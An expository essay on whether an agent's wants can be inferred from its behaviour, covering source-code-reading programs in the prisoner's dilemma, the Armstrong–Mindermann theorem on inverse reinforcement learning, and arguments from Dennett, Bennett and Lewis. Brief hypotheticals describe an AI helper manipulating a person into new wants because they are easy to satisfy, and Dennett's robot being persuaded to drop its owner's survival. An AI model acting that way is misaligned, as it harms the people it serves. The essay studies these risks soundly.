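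In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek also rejects Levi's thesis and answers many of the main arguments for it. Predicting an action may still differ from deciding on it, even if a person can do both at once. In an example from *Prediction and Decision* (2026), neuroscientists implant a chip that controls your thoughts, and they tell you they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You can predict the walk from what they say, but a decision to go would rest on your reasons for walking.

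Rabinowicz has the better argument about the strong thesis. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that she will take the ten can still use the formula to work out what the five would bring her. Certainty is more dangerous, as the five-and-ten problem shows, but Levi's account of it doesn't help the agent. On his view, an agent that is certain it will take the five no longer has the ten as an option, so it hasn't chosen badly. Rabinowicz calls this restriction on what counts as an option controversial. In this case it also excuses a failure that an observer can see, since the agent would have received 10 if its program had returned 10.

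Levi's thesis applies only to the agent who is deliberating. An observer can work out from the code that the agent will take the five, and this does not affect the agent if the observer keeps the prediction to himself. If he announces his predictions, he can be wrong about an agent that always does the opposite of what it hears, even if he knows everything about how it works. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the more general claim that nobody can always predict an agent who is free to choose, even with full information about it and its situation.

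### Programs that read one another's code

The interviewer who reads the guard's code predicts its behaviour and also treats it differently as a result. Computer scientists and economists have studied this kind of situation with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but whatever the other does, a player gets more by defecting. In the version relevant here, the players are programs that read each other's source code before choosing.

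Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, discuss a program they call CliqueBot, which several earlier writers had proposed. It cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects, so two CliqueBots cooperate. Neither programmer could do better by submitting a different program, because CliqueBot would defect against it. But the arrangement is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that such a program will defect against a version of itself that differs only by a comment, a note in the code that doesn't affect what the program does.

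Suppose somebody rewrites CliqueBot in different words but still has it compare its opponents with the text of the *original* CliqueBot. The two programs then have the same policy, since they give the same answer to every opponent. If the original plays against a copy of itself, both cooperate. If it plays against the rewritten program, the rewritten program recognises the original's text and cooperates, while the original finds an unfamiliar text and defects. Two programs with the same policy can therefore get different results against the same opponent.

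Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that would cooperate with more than its own copies. Their FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. It doesn't run the opponent's code, because two programs that did this would simulate each other forever. As long as FairBot's proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it.

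It is hard to guess what FairBot does against another FairBot, because each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. Critch and colleagues gave roughly 100 computer science students and faculty a similar question about a version that searches only proofs up to a certain length. After five minutes' discussion, around 95 per cent guessed that the search would reach its limit without finding a proof and the program would defect.

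The two FairBots cooperate. Each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will, so if there is a proof that both cooperate, both will. This is the condition that Löb's theorem requires, so such a proof exists, and each program finds it and cooperates. The same reasoning led the agent in the five-and-ten problem to act on a proof that the five was better, but here the result is good because the programs act on a proof of cooperation.

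FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, though it would gain by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

| Program | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against a copy of itself | Against FairBot |
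|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

FairBot and PrudentBot read the opponent's code only to learn what the opponent would do. Barasz and colleagues prove that FairBot, PrudentBot and others built on the same plan will treat two programs alike if those programs provably give the same answers to every opponent. Two FairBots can cooperate even if their programmers wrote them in different languages.

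This result assumes that the programs can search for proofs without limit. Critch and colleagues note that their version of FairBot with a limited search cooperates only when it can verify that its opponent will cooperate, so it will defect against a cooperator whose code is too tangled to analyse. Even a program designed to respond only to its opponent's behaviour may therefore treat two opponents differently because one has code that is easier to analyse.

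### Which black-box assumptions survive

We can still describe each of these programs by its policy if we count the opponent's code as an input. CliqueBot's policy fits in one sentence. We can also treat a program as a black box and test it by giving it different opponents to read.

Two programs with the same policy are sure to fare equally well only if other agents respond just to what the programs do. They can fare differently against CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and against any reader that can't work out what a program will do. A program that others read also can't evaluate an action only by the action's own effects. The guard, for example, has to consider what the interviewer will do on reading that it is disposed to steal.

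Predicting a program from its apparent attitude also becomes less reliable. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. It seems more generous than FairBot because it cooperates when in doubt. An observer who took the intentional stance would probably expect two of them to cooperate. But by Löb's theorem, if their searches are long enough, each proves that the other will defect, so both defect. The stance still predicts some behavior correctly, such as that FairBot won't cooperate with a program that always defects. It misleads when each program's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's.

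An agent can't assume that it can study its own choice like any other fact and still compare its options properly. It can safely read its own code if, when choosing, it doesn't mistake "I won't do this" for "this would turn out badly". The chicken rule is one attempt to prevent this mistake.

All this depends on other agents seeing the code that actually runs. If a program can show one text and run another, its opponents must again judge it by its behavior. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code notably artificial, and say that people's ability to read one another's minds resembles it only very slightly. They add that the proofs might take an impractically long time to find.

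## Why behaviour alone does not settle what an agent wants

Predicting what a program will do is enough for an opponent, but someone who wants to help an agent needs to know what it wants, and they could predict its every action without knowing that. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a precise version of this claim in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Some researchers hope that AI systems could use this method to learn what people value and then pursue it on their behalf.

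### Planners and rewards

Most programs of this kind assume that people choose the best action, apart from random slips. But people also repeat the same mistakes, and an observer who doesn't allow for this will draw strange conclusions. In a discussion of *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, one participant suggests that an alien who saw the chances of profit that people pass up might conclude that people don't want to be rich. Another replies that if people take an opportunity once somebody points it out, they probably hadn't noticed it before. But it is generally hard to find out what a person has noticed. They may have seen the opportunity long ago, taken a better one and forgotten the first.

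Armstrong and Mindermann therefore explain a policy by two unknowns. The reward function *R* gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner *p* is a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the person's skill, biases and lapses. A planner and a reward are compatible with the policy π if

*p*(*R*) = π

They make the observer's task as easy as possible by supposing that he already knows the person's whole policy. He would therefore learn nothing more by watching the person for longer, and only has to find the right pair.

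An observer can't tell what an agent wants from its policy alone, because every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof pairs any policy with any reward function, such as one that gives 1 for sleeping in a ditch and 0 for everything else. A planner that ignores its reward function and always returns the chosen policy will return that policy when given the ditch reward, so the two are compatible. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. McGregor and colleagues had to assume that an agent pursues its goal in the best possible way to find that every deterministic policy fits some goal, whereas every policy fits every goal if that assumption is dropped.

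Behaviour leaves some doubt about the reward even when the agent is perfectly rational. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change what the agent does, but this is harmless because the ranking stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a less obvious case, which is like a traveller paying a toll on the road into each town and getting it back, with interest, when he moves on. The payments cancel out, so they make no route better or worse, and nobody watching him can tell whether the tolls exist. If somebody rerouted the roads without changing what each one charges, the payments would no longer cancel and he might drive differently. Watching a rational agent in enough different environments can therefore remove doubts of this sort, but not the doubt about the planner.

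An observer can also mistake a constraint for a want. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that a reward function may include the effects of whatever the observer left out of the model. For example, if the model omits car ownership, a commuter who has no car may appear to prefer the bus.

### A man who always takes the cake

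Suppose a canteen offers a man cake or salad every day, and he always takes the cake. Here are three ways to split his policy into a planner and a reward.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Prediction | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He wants cake and is rational | Takes the food with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Cake | Cake |
| He wants salad and is anti-rational | Takes the food with the lower reward | 0 | 1 | Cake | Salad |
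| He has a fixed habit and wants neither | Takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Cake | Either |

All three predictions come true every day, so watching another thousand lunches would not help the helper choose between them. It still has to bring something. If it always brings cake, the man loses nothing if he is rational and 1 per day if he is anti-rational. If it always brings salad, the losses are reversed. If it tosses a coin, he loses an average of ½ per day in either case, and no method can guarantee a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever a helper does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

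Nobody seriously believes that the man is anti-rational, but the helper should act the same way if the man wants to be healthy and can't resist cake, which is a much more ordinary explanation. A commenter on Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a person who drinks coffee only because he can't wake up without it, and would prefer to drink less. An AI system might correctly infer this. It might also infer that everybody wants heroin, since people who try it then act as if they want it, and that not trying it is a mistake. Both accounts can predict exactly what people do at present, so their predictions don't explain why most of us find the one about coffee believable and the one about heroin appalling.

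Advertising raises the same problem. If a man buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert, he may now want it, or the advert may have made him act against what he wants. The purchase fits both accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system trying to satisfy him might manipulate him even if it thought it very unlikely that he really had the new want. The new want might be so easy to satisfy that the system would expect to gain by creating it.

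### Why the simplest explanation is no better

When several theories fit the same data, one remedy is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest. A preference for short descriptions already helped to tell agents from devices, so it might also help to identify the right planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

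A program that outputs a compatible pair becomes a program for the policy if we add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. So no compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy. But the three explanations in the table have counterparts for any policy π, however complicated:

- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else;
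- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

Each of these three pairs needs only the program for the man's policy, π, and a few extra lines. Suppose the shortest program for π is a billion bits long, the instruction to apply a planner to a reward takes 100 bits, and the extra lines take 200. Then no compatible pair is shorter than a billion bits minus 100, and each of these three is at most a billion plus 200, so all three are within 300 bits of the shortest possible pair.

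Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs of planner and reward degenerate because they only restate the policy. If the planner always takes the action with the highest reward, the man never makes a mistake, so when he gets drunk and knocks over a friend's dresser, he is doing what he most wanted to do.

Simplicity doesn't settle which way round a person's wants are, either. Take whatever pair (*p*, *R*) a sensible judge would choose. Let −*R* be the reward with every number reversed, and let −*p* be the planner that reverses the reward it receives and then does what *p* would do. The two reversals cancel:

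−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

For any sensible account of what a person wants, there is another, almost as short, on which he wants the opposite of everything and systematically fails to get it. Chess programs can show a mild form of this. One program gives good positions high scores and picks the highest, while another treats scores as penalties, gives good positions low ones and picks the lowest. Both play the same moves. We could say that the second program wants to lose and is very bad at it, but everybody takes it to want to win.

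These results depend on the programming language, since a program's length varies between languages and somebody could invent one in which the sensible pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which the constructions above are short, and acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is an open problem. Under the usual way of favouring simplicity, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so a reversed pair that is ten bits longer gets only 1/1,024 of the weight of the original. But another reasonable language might make the reversed pair ten bits shorter, and a helper's choice of lunch for a man should not depend on whether its programming language has a shorter word for "maximum" or for "minimum".

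Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help. A planner that always returns π takes no longer than π itself. A planner that looks for the highest reward would be slower if it had to run π once for every action it compares, but Armstrong and Mindermann let the planner read the reward's code. If the code gives 1 for whatever π does, the planner runs π once and copies it. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because using one degenerate pair in some situations and a different one in the rest can meet that requirement.

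This shows only that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest. To show that Occam's razor favours the wrong pair, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible pair to be considerably longer, which they conjecture and give reasons to believe. A sensible pair must contain a lot of information about people's biases. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair would have to specify the strength of this effect for each person and product. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures and individuals, and a person's account of his own values can change with the order of the questions, so any particular pair includes choices that the policy does not determine. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years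 without finding a simple way to infer wants from behaviour.

### Wants for predicting and wants for satisfying

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong compares Dennett's intentional stance with what he calls the preference stance, which treats something as having preferences but not necessarily as rational in pursuing them. He thinks Dennett does much the same in practice, since anybody who takes the intentional stance towards people has to allow for their lapses in rationality. But Dennett ascribes wants to people in order to predict what they will do, while Armstrong does so in order to satisfy those wants.

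The bystander in Mrs Gardner's kitchen predicted correctly if the car arrived and somebody got out with a bottle of wine. If he had been planning the dinner himself, he would also have needed to know whether the caller enjoyed entertaining his boss or was acting out of fear, though the car would have arrived in either case. Armstrong imagines a superintelligent AI that has all the world's video feeds and can predict and manipulate people perfectly, but concludes that humans are fully rational. "It would not be wrong," he writes, because none of its predictions would fail. But it would be a terrible helper, since it would not distinguish what an addict does from what he wants.

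Dennett's presumption of rationality rules out the possibility that the man who takes the cake is anti-rational, and the theorem shows why observation can't replace this presumption. We can test the presumption by whether it predicts behaviour successfully, but we have no such test when the aim is to satisfy an agent's wants. The presumption also doesn't tell us whether the man is enjoying himself or giving in to temptation.

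People infer one another's wants from behaviour all the time, and do it well, but they rely on shared assumptions as well as the behaviour. In *Is my result wrong*, Armstrong suggests that human brains contain roughly the same machinery for guessing wants, and that it evolved together with the machinery for predicting what people will do. If Helen and Jack both watch Karen, they will come to similar conclusions about what she wants, and those conclusions will help them predict what she does. Karen will agree with them, because she uses similar machinery on her own thoughts, starting from the same assumptions.

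Armstrong offers no experimental evidence for this account, but it would explain where the guesses fail. He expects the guesses to become unreliable for unusual minds, such as AI systems or people who have altered themselves. They vary even among people, and he cites a finding that Americans tend to explain behaviour by a person's character and Indians by the circumstances. Mental machinery that feels simple to use can also be very hard to write down. "Thor is angry" once seemed a simple explanation of thunder, but a program for an angry god would be much longer than the equations of electromagnetism.

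A commenter called Veedrac objected that the mathematics concerns arbitrary functions, whereas people are physical beings. He argued that even if (*p*, *R*) and (−*p*, −*R*) are about equally simple as functions, it doesn't follow that a person competently pursuing a good outcome is as simple as one incompetently pursuing a bad one. But the reversed pair describes the same person with the same brain, and changes which brain states count as wanting something and which count as wanting to avoid it. To rule it out, Veedrac needs some fact about the brain that fixes those labels, and he suggests that there are facts about which mental states are good or bad. The next section is about whether any fact can do this.

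### Kokotajlo's comparison with physics

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, accepted that the degenerate pairs are nearly as short as the shortest pair but denied that this is evidence against Occam's razor. He suggested that the shortest program for a person's policy, π, might compute it by applying the sensible planner to the sensible reward. The degenerate pairs contain a program for π, so they would then contain the sensible pair and a little more. A search that started with the shortest programs would therefore find the sensible pair first.

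He argued that the reasons for the conjecture don't exclude this. The sensible pair is complicated, but so is the policy, which comes from a messy brain in a varied world. The pair contains information about bias that the policy alone lacks, but any way of generating something gives more information than the thing itself, and it need not be longer than the thing's shortest description. The long failure to find a simple theory of human wants doesn't rule one out, since physicists are still searching for the laws of nature too.

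Physics is also Kokotajlo's main example. Physicists explain everything that happens, *E*, by laws *L* that operate on initial conditions *C*, so that *L*(*C*) = *E*. Here too we can construct degenerate pairs, such as a "law" that ignores the initial conditions and produces the history of the universe anyway. If such pairs defeat Occam's razor for people, they should defeat it for physics, and Kokotajlo thinks few philosophers of science would accept that. The choice of laws matters even to somebody who knows everything that happens. Such a person might want to know whether anyone would have launched a nuclear missile if the launch codes had been posted on the internet, and different laws could give different answers.

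Armstrong replied that physics divides naturally into laws and initial conditions, but behaviour has no such natural division into wants and rationality. He also thinks that physicists have a different task. They want to know what happens and what would happen in other circumstances, which an unlimited reasoner with unlimited data could find out. The observer of the cake-eater already knows the equivalent facts about behaviour, because the policy covers situations that never arise, but still doesn't know what the cake-eater wants for lunch.

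"Strong implication of preference uncertainty" contrasts theories of what an agent wants with a theory of gravity in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. No experiment could distinguish the angel theory from Einstein's, so anyone who preferred it would make the same predictions and do no harm. But a helper that adopts the wrong account of a man's wants may ruin his life without making a false prediction. A commenter pointed out that the choice between the theories of gravity would matter to somebody who cared about the angels. That is a fair reply, and it also shows why preferences are different, since a helper that tries to satisfy a man's wants is in the same position as the person who cares about the angels.

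Armstrong defended the conjecture by comparing the policy and the sensible pair to two compressed files. The first unpacks into a picture, and the second unpacks into the same picture plus another detailed one. The second file must be longer unless the extra picture is easy to work out from the shared one. The shared picture stands for the policy, and the extra picture stands for the facts about which actions are mistakes. Kokotajlo answered that this begs the question, because on his hypothesis those facts are easy to work out from the policy. Armstrong granted that there might be an easy way to do this, but said that nobody had found one.

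Kokotajlo is right that this part of the argument is unproved, but he doesn't believe his own hypothesis. He expects a better theory of the brain to explain behaviour by many components rather than one planner and one reward. People would then have to argue about which components a helper should be loyal to and which it should try to improve on, and he thinks that argument might depend on philosophy. His view leads to much the same conclusion as the theorem without relying on the conjecture.

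He also describes a case where simplicity does seem to guide our judgement. A man says he cares about the poor, but he gives little, and he gives it conspicuously and to ineffective charities. We could say that he wants to help the poor and add an excuse for each of these facts, or we could say that he wants people, including himself, to believe that he cares. Both explanations fit his behaviour, but many would choose the second because it needs no excuses. So simplicity can help us choose between two ordinary explanations of what somebody wants. But the explanation that he wants to do exactly what he does needs no excuses either, so something other than simplicity has to rule it out.

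### What looking inside adds

If behaviour isn't enough, the helper could examine the mechanism that produces it. Armstrong distinguishes three degrees of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers the agent's policy. White-box knowledge also covers its algorithm, meaning the algorithm's parts and how they pass information to one another. Structured white-box knowledge adds correct labels for what each part does, such as holding beliefs, holding preferences or selecting actions. People have a mixture of these about each other. They see what others do and interpret it using a built-in theory, for example that someone who freezes on a stage is probably afraid.

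In principle, anyone who can run a program in every environment can learn its policy, and anyone who can read the program can learn its algorithm. Inferring the algorithm from the policy is harder because many algorithms produce the same policy, but Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good guide to choosing between them. He does not think simplicity helps with labelling the algorithm's parts. Suppose two parts both receive information from the senses and send their results to a third. We could call the first "beliefs" and the second "preferences", or the other way round, and the diagram would look the same. We could also apply those two labels to mere wires and call everything else the "action selector", which is close to the fixed habit in the table.

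Reading the algorithm can still help a great deal. *Poker example* presents a case devised by Xavier O'Rourke and developed by Armstrong and Mindermann. Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her two kings and the cards on the table give her a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands.

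She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he has the tens. She wants opposite outcomes in the two cases but is rational in both, so the example doesn't rely on anti-rational planners.

We could find out which it is by reading her algorithm. In one version, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above ½. In the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below ½. But we would have to be confident that the variable called "chance of winning" really represents that. In a brain, where the parts aren't labelled, we would have to work out what each one represents. We could also watch Alice play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. If she calls with the better hand, we will conclude that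 she wants the money, but only because we assume that she is trying to get what she wants.

Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes an agent whose algorithm is short enough to be known completely. The agent has two buttons and keeps pressing the left one. An outsider has a third button, and each time he presses it, the agent switches to its other button. The agent's complete program is consistent with three accounts of what it wants. It may want to press the left button, in which case the outsider's button forces it to do otherwise, as brain surgery might force a person. It may want to press the right button, in which case the outsider's button frees it, as somebody might release a person from tiresome social obligations. Or the outsider's button may change which button the agent enjoys pressing.

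A commenter replied that the example leaves out biology. If the agent were a living creature, we could find out whether switching buttons reduced its evolutionary fitness and, if it did, conclude that the outsider had damaged it. This would be a good reason to prefer one account to another only if we assume that a creature wants what serves its fitness. Dennett's travellers made that assumption about the creatures on their planet. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the assumption is plainly wrong for many human wants.

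Another commenter thought the labels might be easier to find than Armstrong suggests, because they make an agent easier to describe. In ice hockey, the teams change ends for the second period. Somebody who describes each team by the net it is trying to score in can explain why all the players now skate the other way. Somebody who leaves out what the teams want would need a new description. This is a good reason to expect a capable AI system to use some notion of a goal. But we could also explain the players' movements by saying that each team wants to lose and is very bad at it, so the explanation doesn't establish which outcome a helper should bring about.

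### The assumptions that remain

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation can't supply these, for the same reason that, according to David Hume, nobody can deduce what ought to be from what is. Armstrong's examples are that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, that a red face and shouting mean anger, and that a sudden change in what somebody wants usually comes with a personal crisis. He hopes that a few such assumptions will be enough for a program to work out the rest, but he accepts that beliefs, wants and biases may be too tangled for this to work even with very many examples.

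People disagree about how many assumptions it would take to infer what an agent wants from its behaviour. In the discussion of Armstrong's three-button example, a commenter describes picking up a knife and making a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. On the anti-rational account, which holds that he acts against his own wants, he wanted to stab himself. He thinks knowing that he didn't want to is enough to reject that account, and that a collection of such facts would rule out most of the harmful ones. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but that a vast number of others remain, many of them simpler than the right one. Supplying enough information to exclude them all would amount to writing out the right one by hand.

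The commenter's method is better than this reply suggests, because each fact can exclude a large class of reward functions at once. But the sandwich is evidence against the anti-rational account only if we assume that people generally avoid doing what they least want to do. Almost everyone would grant that assumption. We can still infer wants from behaviour, but the theorem shows that we need an assumption like this one to do so.

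Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that very mild errors in the assumed link between wants and behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. The behaviour may not reveal the mistake, because according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), one standard model of noisy rationality can fit any policy that gives every action some chance of being chosen. A method that uses this model will therefore always return a reward for such a policy, but that reward may not be the agent's own.

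Even with the right model of how an agent chooses, we may not be able to tell from its behaviour what it wants. Many people would take £100 today rather than £110 tomorrow, but would choose £110 in 31 days over £100 in 30. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that when people discount the future in such ways, their behaviour generally reveals too little about their reward to determine which policy would be best for them.

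A bias that the observer knows about can help reveal what an agent wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole, with a larger reward in one direction and a smaller one in another. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer can't tell from his path where the larger reward is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer where it is.

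Researchers have also tried to learn the planner from data instead of assuming one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) found that this sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong one. But the method required an approximate planner, and the loss from the approximation was much larger than the gain. The paper recommends combining data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

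Programmers often add normative assumptions without noticing. Armstrong describes a programmer who trains a program to detect clickbait, collecting examples and adjusting the settings until the results look right. Clickbait is something that people click on but don't really want to read, so each example includes the programmer's judgement about what readers want. Armstrong does not object to this as long as programmers know they are doing it, since most people would make similar judgements. He expects the program to do worse with unfamiliar material, where those judgements are less reliable.

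The helper could also ask the man what he wants for lunch. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recommends questions over demonstrations, partly because people often don't behave as they would want a machine to behave. But the man's answer is part of his policy too, and an anti-rational man who wanted salad would ask for cake. To rely on the answer, the helper has to assume that the man knows what he wants and is trying to say so. That assumption is reasonable for lunch, but less safe if the helper asks whether he would be happier without the cake, because he may never have found out.

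## Whether there is a true answer to what an agent wants

The question of whether a man would be happier without the cake may have no answer, although a helper who asks it assumes that it has one, even if the man has never found out what it is. Philosophers call a question underdetermined if the evidence so far fits several answers, though further evidence might decide between them. They call it indeterminate if no fact of any kind settles the answer.

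The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* illustrates the difference with an example from the American philosopher W. V. Quine. A translator meets people whose language nobody else knows, and who say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. He could translate the word as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit-part", because wherever there is one there is also the other. To decide, he might point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the words he takes to mean "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", in which case the answer "yes" fits both translations. Quine concluded that no fact makes either translation right. Dennett thinks that some questions about what people believe and want are like this.

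### The vending machine in Panama

Dennett's 1987 argument starts with a soft-drink machine built in the United States to accept quarters. A coin of the right weight, size and material puts the machine into a state in which it accepts the coin. Its makers treat this state as meaning "this is a US quarter". If a worthless metal disc produces the same state, they say the machine has made a mistake.

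Somebody then moves the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa is legal tender. Standard vending machines can't tell quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 from US quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The mechanism works as before, but accepting a quarter-balboa is now correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake.

Dennett asks whether the machine was right when it accepted its first balboa. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise had picked the machine because it could detect balboas, it was right. If the machine arrived by accident, accepting the coin meant nothing, although later acceptances would mean something once somebody put it to use. Inspecting the mechanism can't settle this, because a machine made to order for Panama would be identical. The meaning of the machine's state depends on what people use the machine for, so if nobody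 has settled on a use, the question of what it means has no answer.

Fodor and the philosopher John Searle accept this for vending machines but not for people. They think a machine's states have only the meaning its users give them, while a person's thoughts have meaning without anyone assigning it. On this view, there is always a fact about what a person has in mind, even if no observer could discover it.

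Dennett uses a thought experiment about a robot to try to undermine this contrast. A man who wants to see the twenty-fifth century has himself put into hibernation until 2401. A fixed shelter could not move if somebody decided to build a motorway through it, so he puts his capsule inside a giant robot that can find energy and escape danger. Since he will be unconscious, the robot has to make its own plans. It may have to compete with other robots for fuel or form alliances with them. It will derive further goals from its task, some of which may take a century or be bad for its owner. Another robot might persuade it to put some other mission ahead of his survival.

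Dennett argues that if artefacts have no wants of their own, and the robot only acts as if it wanted things, then the same is true of people. The biologist Richard Dawkins described living things as survival machines that natural selection has built to preserve their genes, and people can neglect their genes' interests just as the robot can neglect its owner's. But natural selection has no written plans that we could consult, so if two accounts of what an animal's feature is for are equally well supported, Dennett thinks there is no further fact about which is correct. He says the same about what people believe and want.

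The comparison is a good answer to the objection that a want can't be genuine if something else gave it to the agent. It is less clear why such a want should be indeterminate, since the robot's owner could have wanted something definite.

### Flies, bark and leopards

Bennett makes this objection. He doesn't see why a state that owes its meaning to something else should therefore be indeterminate, and he points out that people ascribed beliefs and wants to one another for centuries before anybody had thought of evolution. He still calls Dennett's case for some indeterminacy "unanswerable", and agrees that if no evidence settles whether an animal believes one thing or another, neither answer is right.

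He objects to the vending machine example on three grounds. First, what counts as a mistake by the machine depends on what its present owners want, whereas natural selection concerns an animal's origins, which don't change when someone moves the animal to Panama. Second, the machine is so simple that even if we can't say when it is wrong, we might still be able to say when an animal is. Third, the machine lacks even the primitive sort of goal a thermostat has. It can't be trying to take in coins, because it does nothing to get them. If it were trying to get rid of drinks, either coin would work, so accepting one could not be a mistake.

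Bennett thinks that an animal's behaviour often shows what it wants. He imagines an animal that snaps at flies and sometimes at a fly-sized piece of bark blown past by the wind. It may want flies and mistake the bark for a fly, or it may just want small dark things. If it also catches flies in several other ways and passes up every other chance to eat bark, we have reason to say that it wants flies.

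Dennett treats a monkey's warning cry similarly. When the monkey calls, its companions climb trees. It may want them to believe that there is a leopard nearby, or it may only want them to climb. If it also calls when news of a leopard would make them do something else, such as keep still, then wanting them to climb doesn't explain all the calls, but wanting them to act as if there were a leopard does.

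Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, replied that he had chosen such a simple machine on purpose, so that nobody would think there was a deep fact about its mistakes. People who believe there are deep facts in more complicated cases then have to say which feature of those cases produces them. Complexity doesn't obviously do so, because what one theorist calls wanting food, another may call a list of separate reflexes. Dennett compares a system that follows its goals in a fully principled way to a frictionless bearing, an ideal that real animals only approximate.

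Bennett's tests show that many of these questions are only underdetermined, and that watching the animal in other situations would answer them. But Bennett agrees with Dennett that if nothing the animal would ever do distinguishes wanting flies from wanting flying insects of that size, it doesn't want one rather than the other. They disagree about how tightly the inference from behaviour to wants is constrained, though neither believes in a hidden fact beyond the behaviour.

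According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett still held in 2018 that there can always be "a tie for first" between two interpretations. This is compatible with his mild realism about wants, since the pattern in someone's behaviour can be real even if two descriptions of it are equally good.

### Lewis's question about Karl

David Lewis is more optimistic in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what he would do in other circumstances, but nothing about his mind or language. He asks how these facts determine what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean, not how anyone could find out. Lewis assumes that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they wanted, so anything the physical facts leave open about what Karl wants is indeterminate.

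He proposes six principles that a correct interpretation must satisfy, all of them taken from common sense. Two of them do most of the work for wants. The Rationalization Principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does, so that his act has the highest expected utility of those open to him. The Principle of Charity requires us to represent him as believing and desiring what he ought to, after allowing for his history. Lewis makes this more exact by supposing a common way of reasoning, here called *M*, and a common set of basic values, *V*:

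beliefs = *M*(evidence)

desires = *V*(beliefs)

The same *M* and *V* should produce roughly our beliefs and desires when given our evidence, and roughly Karl's when given his. If Karl grew up where tap water made people ill, the reasoning that leads us to trust our taps will lead him to distrust his, and because he values health as we do, he will want bottled water. The match need only be approximate because training can also change a person's basic values; for example, Karl may have learned to like raw eel.

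The other principles concern language. Karl should generally try to speak truthfully and expect the same of others. The rules of his language should be finite and reasonably simple. His beliefs should show in what he is disposed to say, and they should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours. Lewis prefers to work out Karl's beliefs and desires before the meanings of his words, and at that stage treats speech as another kind of behaviour.

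On Lewis's account, the man who always takes the cake doesn't secretly want the salad. Saying that he does would break the Rationalization Principle, and Lewis thinks nothing counts as a system of desires unless it more or less conforms to his principles. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which shows that any behaviour fits any reward if nothing is assumed about the planner, therefore doesn't refute him. He can say that anyone who understands the word "want" already accepts the assumptions that the theorem shows are needed.

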